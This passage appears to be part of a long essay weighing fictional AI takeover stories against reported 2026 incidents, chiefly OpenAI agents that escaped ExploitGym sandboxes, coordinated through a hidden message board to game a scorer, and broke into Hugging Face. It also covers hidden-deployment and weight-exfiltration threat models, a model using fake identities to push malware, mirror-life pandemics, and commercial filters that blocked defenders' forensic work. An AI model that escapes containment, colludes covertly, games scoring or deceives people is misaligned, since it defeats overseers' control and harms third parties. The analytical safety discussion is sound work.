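The institute concluded that the models of early 2025 were not a credible threat, though they were improving quickly. They could rent cloud machines and copy weights out of a weakly protected system, but they struggled to pass cloud providers' identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. Clippy gets through the identity checks in a few lines, using stolen credentials and the help of some users whom it pays to hack themselves. The cryptocurrency's developers discover the flaw quickly, on Saturday, but Clippy has already cashed out. When funds run low, it takes another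 half a billion dollars by deceiving employees of a games company, and expects nobody to notice for a week. In Gwern's plot, Clippy has the least trouble with the task real models found hardest, securing the money and compute to survive.

The institute has also built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from reconnaissance to full control. In a March 2026 paper, its researchers reported that the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, with the same limit on how much text the models could process. The best single run reached step 22. A month later, the institute reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it shows how well a model can attack when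 nobody responds. The results are better evidence that models can attack outside systems than that they can carry out the later stages of a takeover.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In a real case in July 2026, AI agents got out of their sandboxes during an OpenAI test, reached the Internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength.

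Three outside researchers, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had used a shared internal service as a secret message board. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

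According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test, but they were 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation for Redwood under the same title, reports that they needed four hours to find a universal cheat. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got their answers, so they started a large joint effort to fool it.

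Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for the solutions online. In both accounts the agents were trying to get a high score, which makes the attack reward hacking on a very large scale. HQU also starts out seeking reward but ends up seeking control of the world, while the OpenAI agents seem to have been trying to pass a test.

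Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access in several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Detection was slow even though, unlike at MoogleBook, alarms did go off. The first sign came in early May, when an agent with another impossible task tried and failed to reach the Internet through the shared service. By 26 May agents had succeeded, and around the same time an internal team saw some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the weak points they knew about. OpenAI restarted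 the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the Internet the next day.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the attackers were its agents until 20 July, after an alert about separate activity in its own systems. That was 55 days after agents had first got onto the Internet and 23 days after the first alert that OpenAI's staff investigated. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

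MoogleBook, the company in Gwern's story, is less of a caricature than readers could reasonably have thought. In the story, outsiders notice Clippy within five days. OpenAI had monitoring tools and people who responded to them, and still took much longer to recognize what was happening. Its staff had seen most of the evidence, but the people in charge of responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, so each alert looked like a separate problem with its own fix.

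### Whether any model copied its own weights

OpenAI's account of the intrusion lists credentials, program code and private data among the things the agents took, but not model weights. The July incident is therefore clearly a case of acting outside. The agents' models ran on OpenAI's chips throughout.

The OpenAI agents controlled dozens of other people's servers but had no control over whether they themselves kept running. *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a timeline in which most agents, including the coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. Nobody knows why. Wijk and colleagues found only that a large share of the agents in two batches, which had started at different times, cut off at that point. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out the next day. Clippy could have carried on after such a cut-off, because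 its copies ran on machines that its developer could not switch off.

Their work did survive. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model, in a separate run, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used them to become administrators of one of OpenAI's research clusters. None of the stories has a scene like this. Clippy and U3 survive as copies of themselves, but here the attack resumed because a different model found what earlier agents had left.

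The evidence about weights is also weakest for the cluster break-in. OpenAI's account of the break-in includes no attempt to copy a model. But the outside investigators covered only 7 to 13 July, so nobody independent has checked the period when agents had the most power inside the company. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, complained about this gap and added that the investigators could not run the main model. Another pointed out that OpenAI could remove material from the text. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important that they did not disclose. OpenAI later moved the models' weights to restricted storage and began encrypting them with new keys, which was sensible whether or not any agent had come near them.

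Size is one obstacle to copying weights. A trillion-weight model compressed to 500 gigabytes is nearly 700 times as large as the 731-megabyte private file that the agents downloaded from an outside service. Sending the model takes a little over an hour at a gigabit a second and more than four days at ten megabits a second, so a company that caps outgoing traffic has more time to react. The extra time helps only if someone is monitoring the systems, and OpenAI did not discover that the agents were its own until nine days after their first commands on Hugging Face's servers.

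A copy on another computer would not have helped any agent pass ExploitGym, so the fact that none tried to make one is weak evidence about whether they could have. The incident still raises the probability of the stories' whole sequence. Someone who had given each of the three parts a one-in-ten chance at a particular company, each conditional on the one before, would have put the sequence at one in 1,000. Once agents there have acted outside, the estimate should rise to one in 100, and perhaps higher, since agents that can find zero-days may be good at other kinds of theft.

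One of the investigators drew a much more alarming conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compared the incident with the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which single agents edited their tests or opened files they were not supposed to see. By comparison, the incident felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In her scenario, agents take over from inside the AI company, without escaping. They first set up a hidden deployment, meaning copies that run on the company's computers without its knowledge. They then bring in newer and better models, weaken the monitoring, and gain ground as the company hands over more of its work. In the end, governments and armies depend on the result.

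This is close to the plot of U3, and it doesn't require a stolen copy or a hidden server. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the hidden deployment within about six months. She conceded that the agents in July had hardly tried to be stealthy or to play a long game. She was worried because they seemed capable of both if they had been trying to fool people instead of an automated scorer.

Readers were unsure how to interpret the 50%. One listed the usual ways an AI might seize power, such as nanotechnology, a robot coup, pathogens and nuclear weapons, and thought most would not be available in six months. Another replied that Cotra was predicting only the hidden deployment for that period. That reading is more defensible, and it means that most of the distance to a takeover lies in steps nobody has observed. Under either reading, the percentage is hard to check because no AI takeover has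 ever happened.

The real agents also cooperated less smoothly than Clippy's copies. Copies of one model do not have to agree, though enough of them did in July to carry out a serious attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 found the message board and took part. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to deceive people, although it had earlier supplied the credentials for the attack. Some agents pressed others to risk failing their own tasks for the good of the group, and several took that risk. A reader under the LessWrong post noticed parallels with *The Terrarium*, a story on the same site in which agents talk each other into sacrifice.

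### Other cases disclosed in 2026

According to METR, Anthropic had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

One case involved deceiving people, which is half of ALICE's method. In *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, CBS News described a model that invented identities to get real people to approve malicious code. Anthropic published an internal review in October. According to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. When its first efforts failed, the model used fake identities to press the maintainer of a real code project to accept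 malware. Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. The company said its newer models were less likely to do this. Mukobi covers ALICE's manipulation of Google employees in a single phrase, which this case makes more believable, though the model was persistent rather than subtle in trying to fool the maintainer.

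The other entries on the Associated Press list are milder than the Hugging Face attack and add little to the case for takeover. The research lab Transluce reported in September that AI agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. Transluce could not confidently trace the attempts to OpenAI, but said they resembled activity it had already linked to the company's agents. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had instructions to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose website marked it as spam.

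In October the Canadian company Cohere reported that Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, had instead examined the machine it was on and tried to send a small test file to a server in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection. *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*, in The Vanguard USA, covers the dispute that followed. Cohere said the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000 and that the company could not tell whether anybody had intended it. Researchers who looked at the evidence thought it was probably left over from untidy training. Cohere competes with Alibaba, which is a reason for some caution about its report.

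In none of the cases described here did anyone report a model copying its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control.

### Defenders, containment and hardware

AI also helped the defenders at Hugging Face. When staff began to analyse the attack, they first gave their records to leading commercial models. Willison recounts that the providers' safety filters blocked the material because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely available weights, on their own machines, and it helped them work out what had happened. The defenders were still in a weaker position, because OpenAI had removed restrictions from the attacking models while the restrictions on the commercial models kept the defenders from using them.

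Recorded Future argued in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that defenders will need their own AI agents to counter hostile ones, and must also stop those agents from going beyond their job. As a security company it has an interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI reached much the same one and plans to keep using its own models to look for holes in its defences. The stories mostly leave out AI defenders. Gwern's story has one serious one, LevAIthan, which is slow by design, and nobody in Browning's briefing proposes using AI to hunt ALICE.

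People who use AI defenders have to trust them, a problem that U3's company shares. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken a small part in the attack. In one instance the agent described a deceptive act so mildly that its summary was misleading, though they found no evidence that it did so on purpose. A model that sympathised with the attackers could easily help them in this kind of investigation.

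Another reply is that people contained the real incidents, which is true. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down every job using the internal model's family except one overlooked version, which it found on 29 July. It also rebuilt the compromised cluster. The company believes its normal safeguards would have prevented most of the trouble. In one early experiment, the software and instructions that come with its public products cut the tendency to attack other systems more than a hundredfold. The Associated Press notes that industry critics blame many of the incidents on the companies' poor security.

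Some readers asked why OpenAI hadn't unplugged the test machines. The agents had no direct Internet access, but their tasks needed software packages, and the service that supplied the packages had wider network access than the agents did. MoogleBook gave HQU live Internet access for a similar reason. Tests can be completely isolated, and Cohere's sandbox worked, but complete isolation would mean giving up some of what makes agents useful. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

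Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* discusses the faulty test environment and the usefulness of AI to the defenders, but concludes that people who use them to play the incident down are missing the point, which is that a misaligned AI went rogue. The agents tried to get out because of their training, and bad security let them succeed. A company that fixes the sandbox could still have models that look for other ways out.

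The hardware reply concerns whether a model could survive after escaping. A large model needs many expensive chips, a lot of electricity and somebody to pay for both, which makes it easier to find. The case of the July agents supports this to some degree. They controlled 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but those machines handled data sets, and the agents used some of them to run commands and collect credentials. To run a leading model, such a collection of servers would have to hold the model's weights in memory and produce answers at a useful speed while the owners were looking for intruders.

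Gwern gets around this by assuming that compression barely weakens the model. Clippy's smaller copies are 1% of the original size and only 1% less capable, so a hacked phone is nearly as useful as a hacked data centre, apart from the slow connection. If shrinking a model weakened it much more than that, a billion phones would hold a billion copies that were far less capable than the original.

Anthropic has since raised a modest version of the same possibility, a worm that spreads itself across poorly protected household devices such as televisions and ovens. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such a worm "would be challenging to shut down", and reports its view that small models may be months away from spreading this way. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns AI 'Worms' Could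 Soon Spread on Their Own* (2026), current systems are still too unreliable. The worm would be a nuisance, perhaps an expensive one, and the first real case of a model copying its own weights, which all three stories depend on or use. But a model small enough to run on these devices would probably be far too weak to plan a takeover, unless Gwern's rate of compression turns out to be realistic.

The hardware reply does not apply to U3 or to the hidden deployment that Cotra describes. An AI that stays inside the company runs on chips the company owns and powers, in a building where heavy use of compute is normal. Anyone looking for it would have to check which of the company's jobs nobody had ordered.

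## Engineered pandemics and other means of killing or disabling people

U3 is the only AI in the three main stories that uses an engineered pandemic. Gwern's Clippy kills people with nanomachines, and ALICE has not killed people on a large scale by the end of Mukobi's story. U3's and Clippy's weapons are not entirely distinct, because Clippy's nanomachines copy themselves and spread without supervision, and Gwern called them synthesised plagues when readers overlooked them.

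In Clymer's plot, the pandemic removes human resistance without an army. Military planners often allow about 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants of an occupied country, or 160 million for eight billion people. None of the AIs in these stories has nearly that many robots. A disease spreads from person to person, and unlike a nuclear war it leaves power stations and factories standing. The conventional war that U3 starts beforehand would also help, since countries at war are unlikely to share samples, vaccines or honest news about an outbreak.

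In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy can also disable people without killing them, by keeping them arguing online. One copy can write a reply every second, enough to occupy more than 3,600 people if each of them gets an answer about once an hour. At that rate 2.2 million copies could occupy everyone on Earth, and Clippy has a billion machines. But most people don't spend their day arguing with strangers, and an engineer who is arguing online can still switch off a server. Gwern calls this kind of control relatively weak, a matter of nudging, but it is enough for Clippy, which only has to confuse people for a few days.

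A reader of the ALICE story suggested something more permanent, a biological weapon that would let the AI control people directly, as some parasitic fungi control ants. The reader thought this would be fairly trivial for an AI that could predict how molecules move. It would be very useful because the victims could keep running the power stations. But the fungus only has to make an ant climb a plant and bite down, which is much simpler than making a person do a skilled job, and understanding a brain takes much more than understanding molecules.

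### From nanomachines to living things

In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the humans beat the aliens with tiny machines that assemble themselves from a few vials. Nanotechnology kept this role in forum writing for years, and sceptics such as Nintil complained about it. Gwern's 2022 story partly abandoned it. In the story, the classic version, "grey goo", a single virus-sized machine that can take any molecule apart, is infeasible for thermodynamic and chemical reasons. Clippy2, the story's AI, instead uses an ecosystem of simpler machines, each with room for a neural network of about 10,000 parameters. It trains them to spread and coordinate so that it doesn't have to spend much of its own thinking on them. Gwern mentions networks of living cells and "xenobots", small robots made from frog cells, as models for these machines.

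anithite (2023), in *Green goo is plausible*, went the rest of the way to biology. The post appeared on LessWrong on 18 April 2023, as a reply to an argument that grey goo was unlikely, and has 67 points. anithite starts from PoignardAzur's question of how an AI would keep the power on once everybody was dead. The answer is to engineer organisms that do the work.

In the post, anithite argues from existing organisms that engineered vegetation could grow and spread very quickly. A corn seed weighing a quarter of a gram produces a cob weighing a quarter of a kilogram in about 80 days. That thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, or one roughly every eight days. Some algae double in a day and a half. Invasive species such as kudzu, a vine that has overrun parts of the American South, show how badly an ecosystem can cope with a plant that is new to it. Evolution works slowly and without foresight,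 so anithite expects an intelligent designer to do far better, and imagines a vast mat of vegetation that grows from standard parts, digests whatever it reaches, and supplies sap to run generators.

These growth rates are harder to apply to a large mat than the post suggests. A plant in a field can double in eight days because it has light and space around it, but a wide mat can expand only at its edge. anithite suggests that the edge could easily advance 100 metres a day. At that speed, the mat would take about 55 years to reach 2,000 kilometres from its starting point. The post therefore adds fast-growing shoots that advance between 1 and 100 kilometres a day, which would cover the same distance in between five and a half years and 20 days, and flying carriers that would be faster still. The speed of the takeover depends almost entirely on these additions, for which there is weaker evidence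 in nature.

anithite ends by saying that strategies based on hacking or coercion are probably easier. A later reviewer on the site valued the post for lowering the bar, since an AI would not need the "dry" nanotechnology, made of tiny rigid machines, that Yudkowsky had in mind. But the reviewer noted that the AI would still have to build an entire scientific discipline practically from scratch, which many people would find implausible, and thought digital tyranny a better example of the least an AI would need. The change from nanomachines to organisms removes doubts about whether such things can exist at all. It leaves open who would do the experiments, and how long they would take.

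### Mirror life

The mirror life in U3's pandemic comes from a real scientific debate. All known life uses molecules of one "handedness", and mirror life would use the other. Clymer posted the story seven weeks after the issue of *Science* in which 38 researchers warned about mirror life, so he probably had the warning in mind. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and could also escape many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out that a mirror organism would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

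Most of the authors had been sceptical at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. They now recommend that nobody do so unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is not real. The idea is much older than the takeover stories. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop on the subject, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter in *Science*, which said that such life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from normal life.

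U3's schedule is hard to reconcile with the scientists' estimates. Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health, a magazine about international health policy. Clymer's whole story takes about two years. If U3 had a year for this part of its plan, it would have to work 10 to 30 times as fast as the scientists expected. A superintelligence would save a lot of time on design, but it would still have to wait for living cells to grow during experiments.

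U3 could not take over somebody else's project either. As far as the two authors knew, every research effort aimed at mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Work on individual mirror molecules continues because they may make good medicines. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, as laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

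Other scientists are less sure about the danger. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which speakers said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking, that opinions on the immune system's response varied widely, and that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. These are individual speakers' points, which the Academies did not endorse. Nobody can test the worst case without making the organism, so anyone who calls U3's weapon realistic is relying on an analysis that its authors describe as necessarily uncertain.

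Starting from the possibility that mirror life is dangerous, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that prevention has to come before the first mirror organism exists, because the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. They want the United States to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects that another country is doing so, since mistrust could start the competition they fear. An AI could exploit that mistrust by forging intelligence, as U3 does to start its war, and do great harm without a laboratory.

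Human governments have an obvious reason not to use such a weapon, since it would also attack their own people and crops. An article in Think Global Health describes it as hard to imagine anyone wanting to use mirror bacteria this way, except perhaps an extremist group seeking to cause as much harm as possible. An AI doesn't eat or fall ill, so much of this deterrent wouldn't apply to it. U3 still has some reason for caution, because it depends on human collaborators and keeps a few survivors, and it would have to protect them and their food crops from its own weapon. anithite's AI would have an even bigger problem, since a microbe that could infect a large share of plant species might also infect the plants that power its data centres.

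### What AI has added to laboratory work so far

In any of these plots, people would have to do much of the laboratory work unless the AI had good robots. The best public evidence on whether AI can guide people through such work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, from June to August 2025. They were randomly assigned to use either the Internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people) or the Internet alone (76 people). Everyone worked on five tasks that together represented a demanding piece of biology. The main test was whether a participant could complete a core sequence of three.

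Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the chance, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

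The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were much harder for beginners than expected. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect when beginners use mid-2025 models, and weak evidence about anything smaller. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

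Anthropic and OpenAI had already taken precautions in case the help was serious. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In August OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive proof. Participants in the trial used both models without the companies' safety filters, but GPT-5 came out only about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial's results don't contradict the companies' decisions, because the companies were considering what they could rule out, while Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved.

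Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows what to do with one's hands. Over the eight weeks, the participants who had AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became surer that it would have helped them. A superintelligence in one of these stories would give better advice than the models of 2025, which were sometimes wrong. But the person following its advice would still need to learn a manual skill and describe accurately what had gone wrong.

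U3 can get around some of this by recruiting people who are already trained. This would be harder for ALICE, which threatens strangers into delivering materials, and for anithite's AI, which begins with people who don't know what they are helping with. Recruiting more helpers makes it more likely that one of them succeeds, but also that one of them talks. If each of 100 helpers independently has a 5% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The AI would also have to get its materials past any checks suppliers make. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would hinder anithite's AI because it begins its laboratory work with DNA ordered by mail. Hong and colleagues' trial did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, so its participants had an easier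 job than an AI's helpers would.

### Survivors and defenders

A pandemic spreads unevenly. Some people live on remote islands or work in submarines, and others would isolate themselves as soon as they heard the news. If a disease killed 99% of humanity, 80 million people would still be alive, about as many as live in Germany. Many would have survived because of isolation or early warning, and some would be soldiers in protected bases with working weapons.

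The disease does not have to reach everyone in any of these stories. U3 only needs a collapse deep enough for its hidden bases to outgrow what is left of the governments. Clippy's machines spread and coordinate by themselves, so they could later reach people who escaped at first. In anithite's scenario, the new organisms are eating the landscape around the survivors. U3's approach requires the least of the disease and the most of what follows, because U3 has to win a contest with people who know by then that somebody is trying to kill them.

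Governments could also fight the disease by closing borders, distributing masks and developing vaccines, with help from their own AI systems. Vitalik Buterin doubts the biological attack in *AI 2027* largely because of such defenses. His objection is strong where many groups have good AI. In Clymer's plot, though, governments would naturally ask the company that makes U3 for help with a vaccine, and U3 would do the research. A government could avoid that only if it already distrusted U3 or had an independent system nearly as capable.

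Mirror life would make defence harder. Adamala and colleagues thought countermeasures, including new antibiotics and resistant crops, might protect some people in some places. But they judged them very unlikely to stop mirror bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems, mainly because nobody could deploy them widely enough. Kalra and colleagues therefore treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. Mirror organisms could also be hard to detect. According to News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a “mirror” cell*, researchers in October 2026 proposed a test based on fluorescent dyes, but they have not shown that it works on mirror organisms, which don't yet exist.

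Mirror life also has drawbacks as a surprise weapon. Bacteria that spread through soil, water and animals might take a long time to reach most people, though the warning in *Science* gives no timetable. A slow catastrophe would give governments time to look for its cause, which may be why U3 also uses fast-spreading pathogens.

### Power and factories after the people are gone

An AI that kills most people has to keep its computers running without them, and it would lose electricity first. Power stations need fuel deliveries, repairs and people in control rooms, and without these the grid would probably fail within days or weeks. Chips last longer: if 10% of them broke each year and the AI made no new ones, it would take more than six years to lose half. So the AI needs its own power supply before the first deaths, but can take several years to build its first chip factory.

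anithite's plan gets this order right. The AI plants some of its engineered vegetation near a data centre before releasing anything, and as a reserve sets up small clusters of a dozen or so chips that run on "a yard's worth" of it. The yard is too small. Averaged over day and night, sunlight delivers very roughly 200 watts to a square metre of ground. Ordinary crops store about 1% of that, and a generator might turn a third of what they store into electricity, which leaves about 0.7 watts. A dozen AI chips with their servers and cooling need something like 10,000 watts, and so about 15,000 square metres of plants, or two football pitches. Plants five times as efficient would still need 3,000.

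On the same figures, a large data centre that uses 100 megawatts would need about 150 square kilometres. This is not much land in a world without farmers, but before the pandemic somebody would surely notice that much of an unknown plant beside a data centre. The AI would therefore have to run on its small reserve while the rest grew. It would have far less compute than before the attack, just when it had to deal with survivors and rebuild everything.

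Factories are a harder problem for the AI than power. anithite's list includes collecting the world's remaining chips and restarting the minimum needed to make new ones, but a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers, and the post doesn't say who would do their work. In Gwern's story, Clippy2 starts manufacturing hardware for its own needs around the day it comes online. It can learn to use a new robot body in seconds, but the story never mentions where it finds enough robots. In both cases the AI has to rebuild much of the industrial economy after destroying its workforce.

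U3 and the AI in Turchin's scenario do more of the building first, while people are still around to help, and U3 keeps its collaborators afterwards to run the machines.

ALICE still depends on people when its story ends. It runs in data centres that people own, and Browning can only guess that it may want to trade. But as long as ALICE needs human crews to run the power stations, it has a practical reason to keep people alive and at work, whatever it thinks of them. A deal made then would become less safe with every robot ALICE built, because it would need those crews less.

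## How fast the stories move, and how fast AI research has moved

ALICE's need for human crews protects people, but how long that need lasts depends on how fast ALICE improves. The three main stories move at very different speeds.

| | Clippy | ALICE | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About a week | About a year | About two years |
| Starting point | The escape from MoogleBook | New training methods at OpenAI and DeepMind, January 2024 | Models that can operate a computer, early 2025 |
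| End point | 1,000 copies of a model that matches or beats the best human minds at almost everything | The escape of an AI that is probably smarter than everyone who ever lived | U3's control of the Earth |
| Main source of speed | Rented and stolen compute | Automated research | Automated research |

The two years in U3's story include the war, the pandemic and the conquest, so U3 must become superintelligent well before they end. The year in ALICE's story ends with the escape, before any takeover. The week in Clippy's story leaves out the training run, which would add only a day.

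### Taking hardware or automating research

In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a lucky training run gives HQU its first jump in ability. The largest training runs in the story double in size every 18 months, so a run 1,000 times the record should be about 15 years away. Real training compute has grown faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, which would cut the wait to between four and five years. After the escape, Clippy needs only a week, mostly because it uses chips that other people have already bought and plugged in. Its worm spreads across the public Internet in 15 minutes.

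The plot depends as much on a research discovery as on the billion machines. Gwern concedes that a botnet would normally take so long to train a model of Clippy2's size that people would shut it down first. Clippy gets around this by finding a training method that does decades of work in days.

ALICE and U3 are developed on their makers' own chips, and AI systems speed up their development by taking over the research. Browning's briefing gives enough figures to check how this would work.

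### How much research DeepMind would have to automate

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI does a share f of it in no time at all. People still need 100 × (1 − f) days for the rest, so the project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f).

This is Amdahl's law, which Gwern uses to explain why LevAIthan is slow. Automating 50% of the work doubles the speed, as Browning says of DeepMind in August. Automating 80% gives a 5-fold speedup, and 90% gives a 10-fold speedup. By December, Browning has DeepMind's systems improving dozens or perhaps hundreds of times faster than people alone could improve them. A 50-fold speedup requires 98% automation, a 100-fold speedup requires 99%, and a 200-fold speedup requires 99.5%.

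Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few percentage points of the work. Going from 90% to 99% cuts people's part of the project from ten days to one. If DeepMind's speed-up were 2x in August, 5x in September, 10x in October, 20x in November and 50x in December, those five months would contain 87 months of research at the old pace, or a little over seven years. December would account for 50 of the 87, so anyone who judged the danger by the results up to the end of November would have seen less than half of the research.

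The formula leaves out a good deal. AI does not work in no time, and if it does its share s times as fast as people, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. If agents did 99% of the research five times as fast as people, and the rest still went at human speed, the research as a whole would go only about 4.8 times as fast. Running many copies in parallel speeds up work that splits into independent pieces, but not work where each step depends on the result of the last.

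Experiments are a harder limit. If 20 of the project's 100 days are spent waiting for training runs, it can never go more than five times as fast, however clever the AI is. Browning says ideas were mostly easy to come by and DeepMind only had to test many of them quickly in parallel, but testing uses up compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. They also cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. To do fifty times as much research in December, DeepMind would need far more chips or far more information from each experiment.

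Some parts of the work may also be easier to improve than others, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by nearly half, and then progress stops until somebody improves the other. A laboratory in the middle of such a spurt could easily mistake it for the start of much larger gains.

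However, the formula may understate the gain, because it leaves out research that nobody would have bothered to do without cheap AI labour, such as trying a thousand minor variations on a method.

Mukobi told a reader that his main question was how to make AI development X times faster, at which point 20 years of human work would take 20/X years. That is under five months if X is 50 and ten years if X is 2.

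### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, which gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long skilled people need to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that METR expects it to complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. In May, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon therefore doubled at least four times in about 15 months.

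The 16-hour figure is uncertain. METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable with the tasks it was using. Its January set had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them. A correction that METR (2026) explained in March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the data, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has been above 30 minutes, so this finding mostly affects how impressive the earlier progress was. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026)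 allows for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make any single horizon 2.3 times too high or too low.

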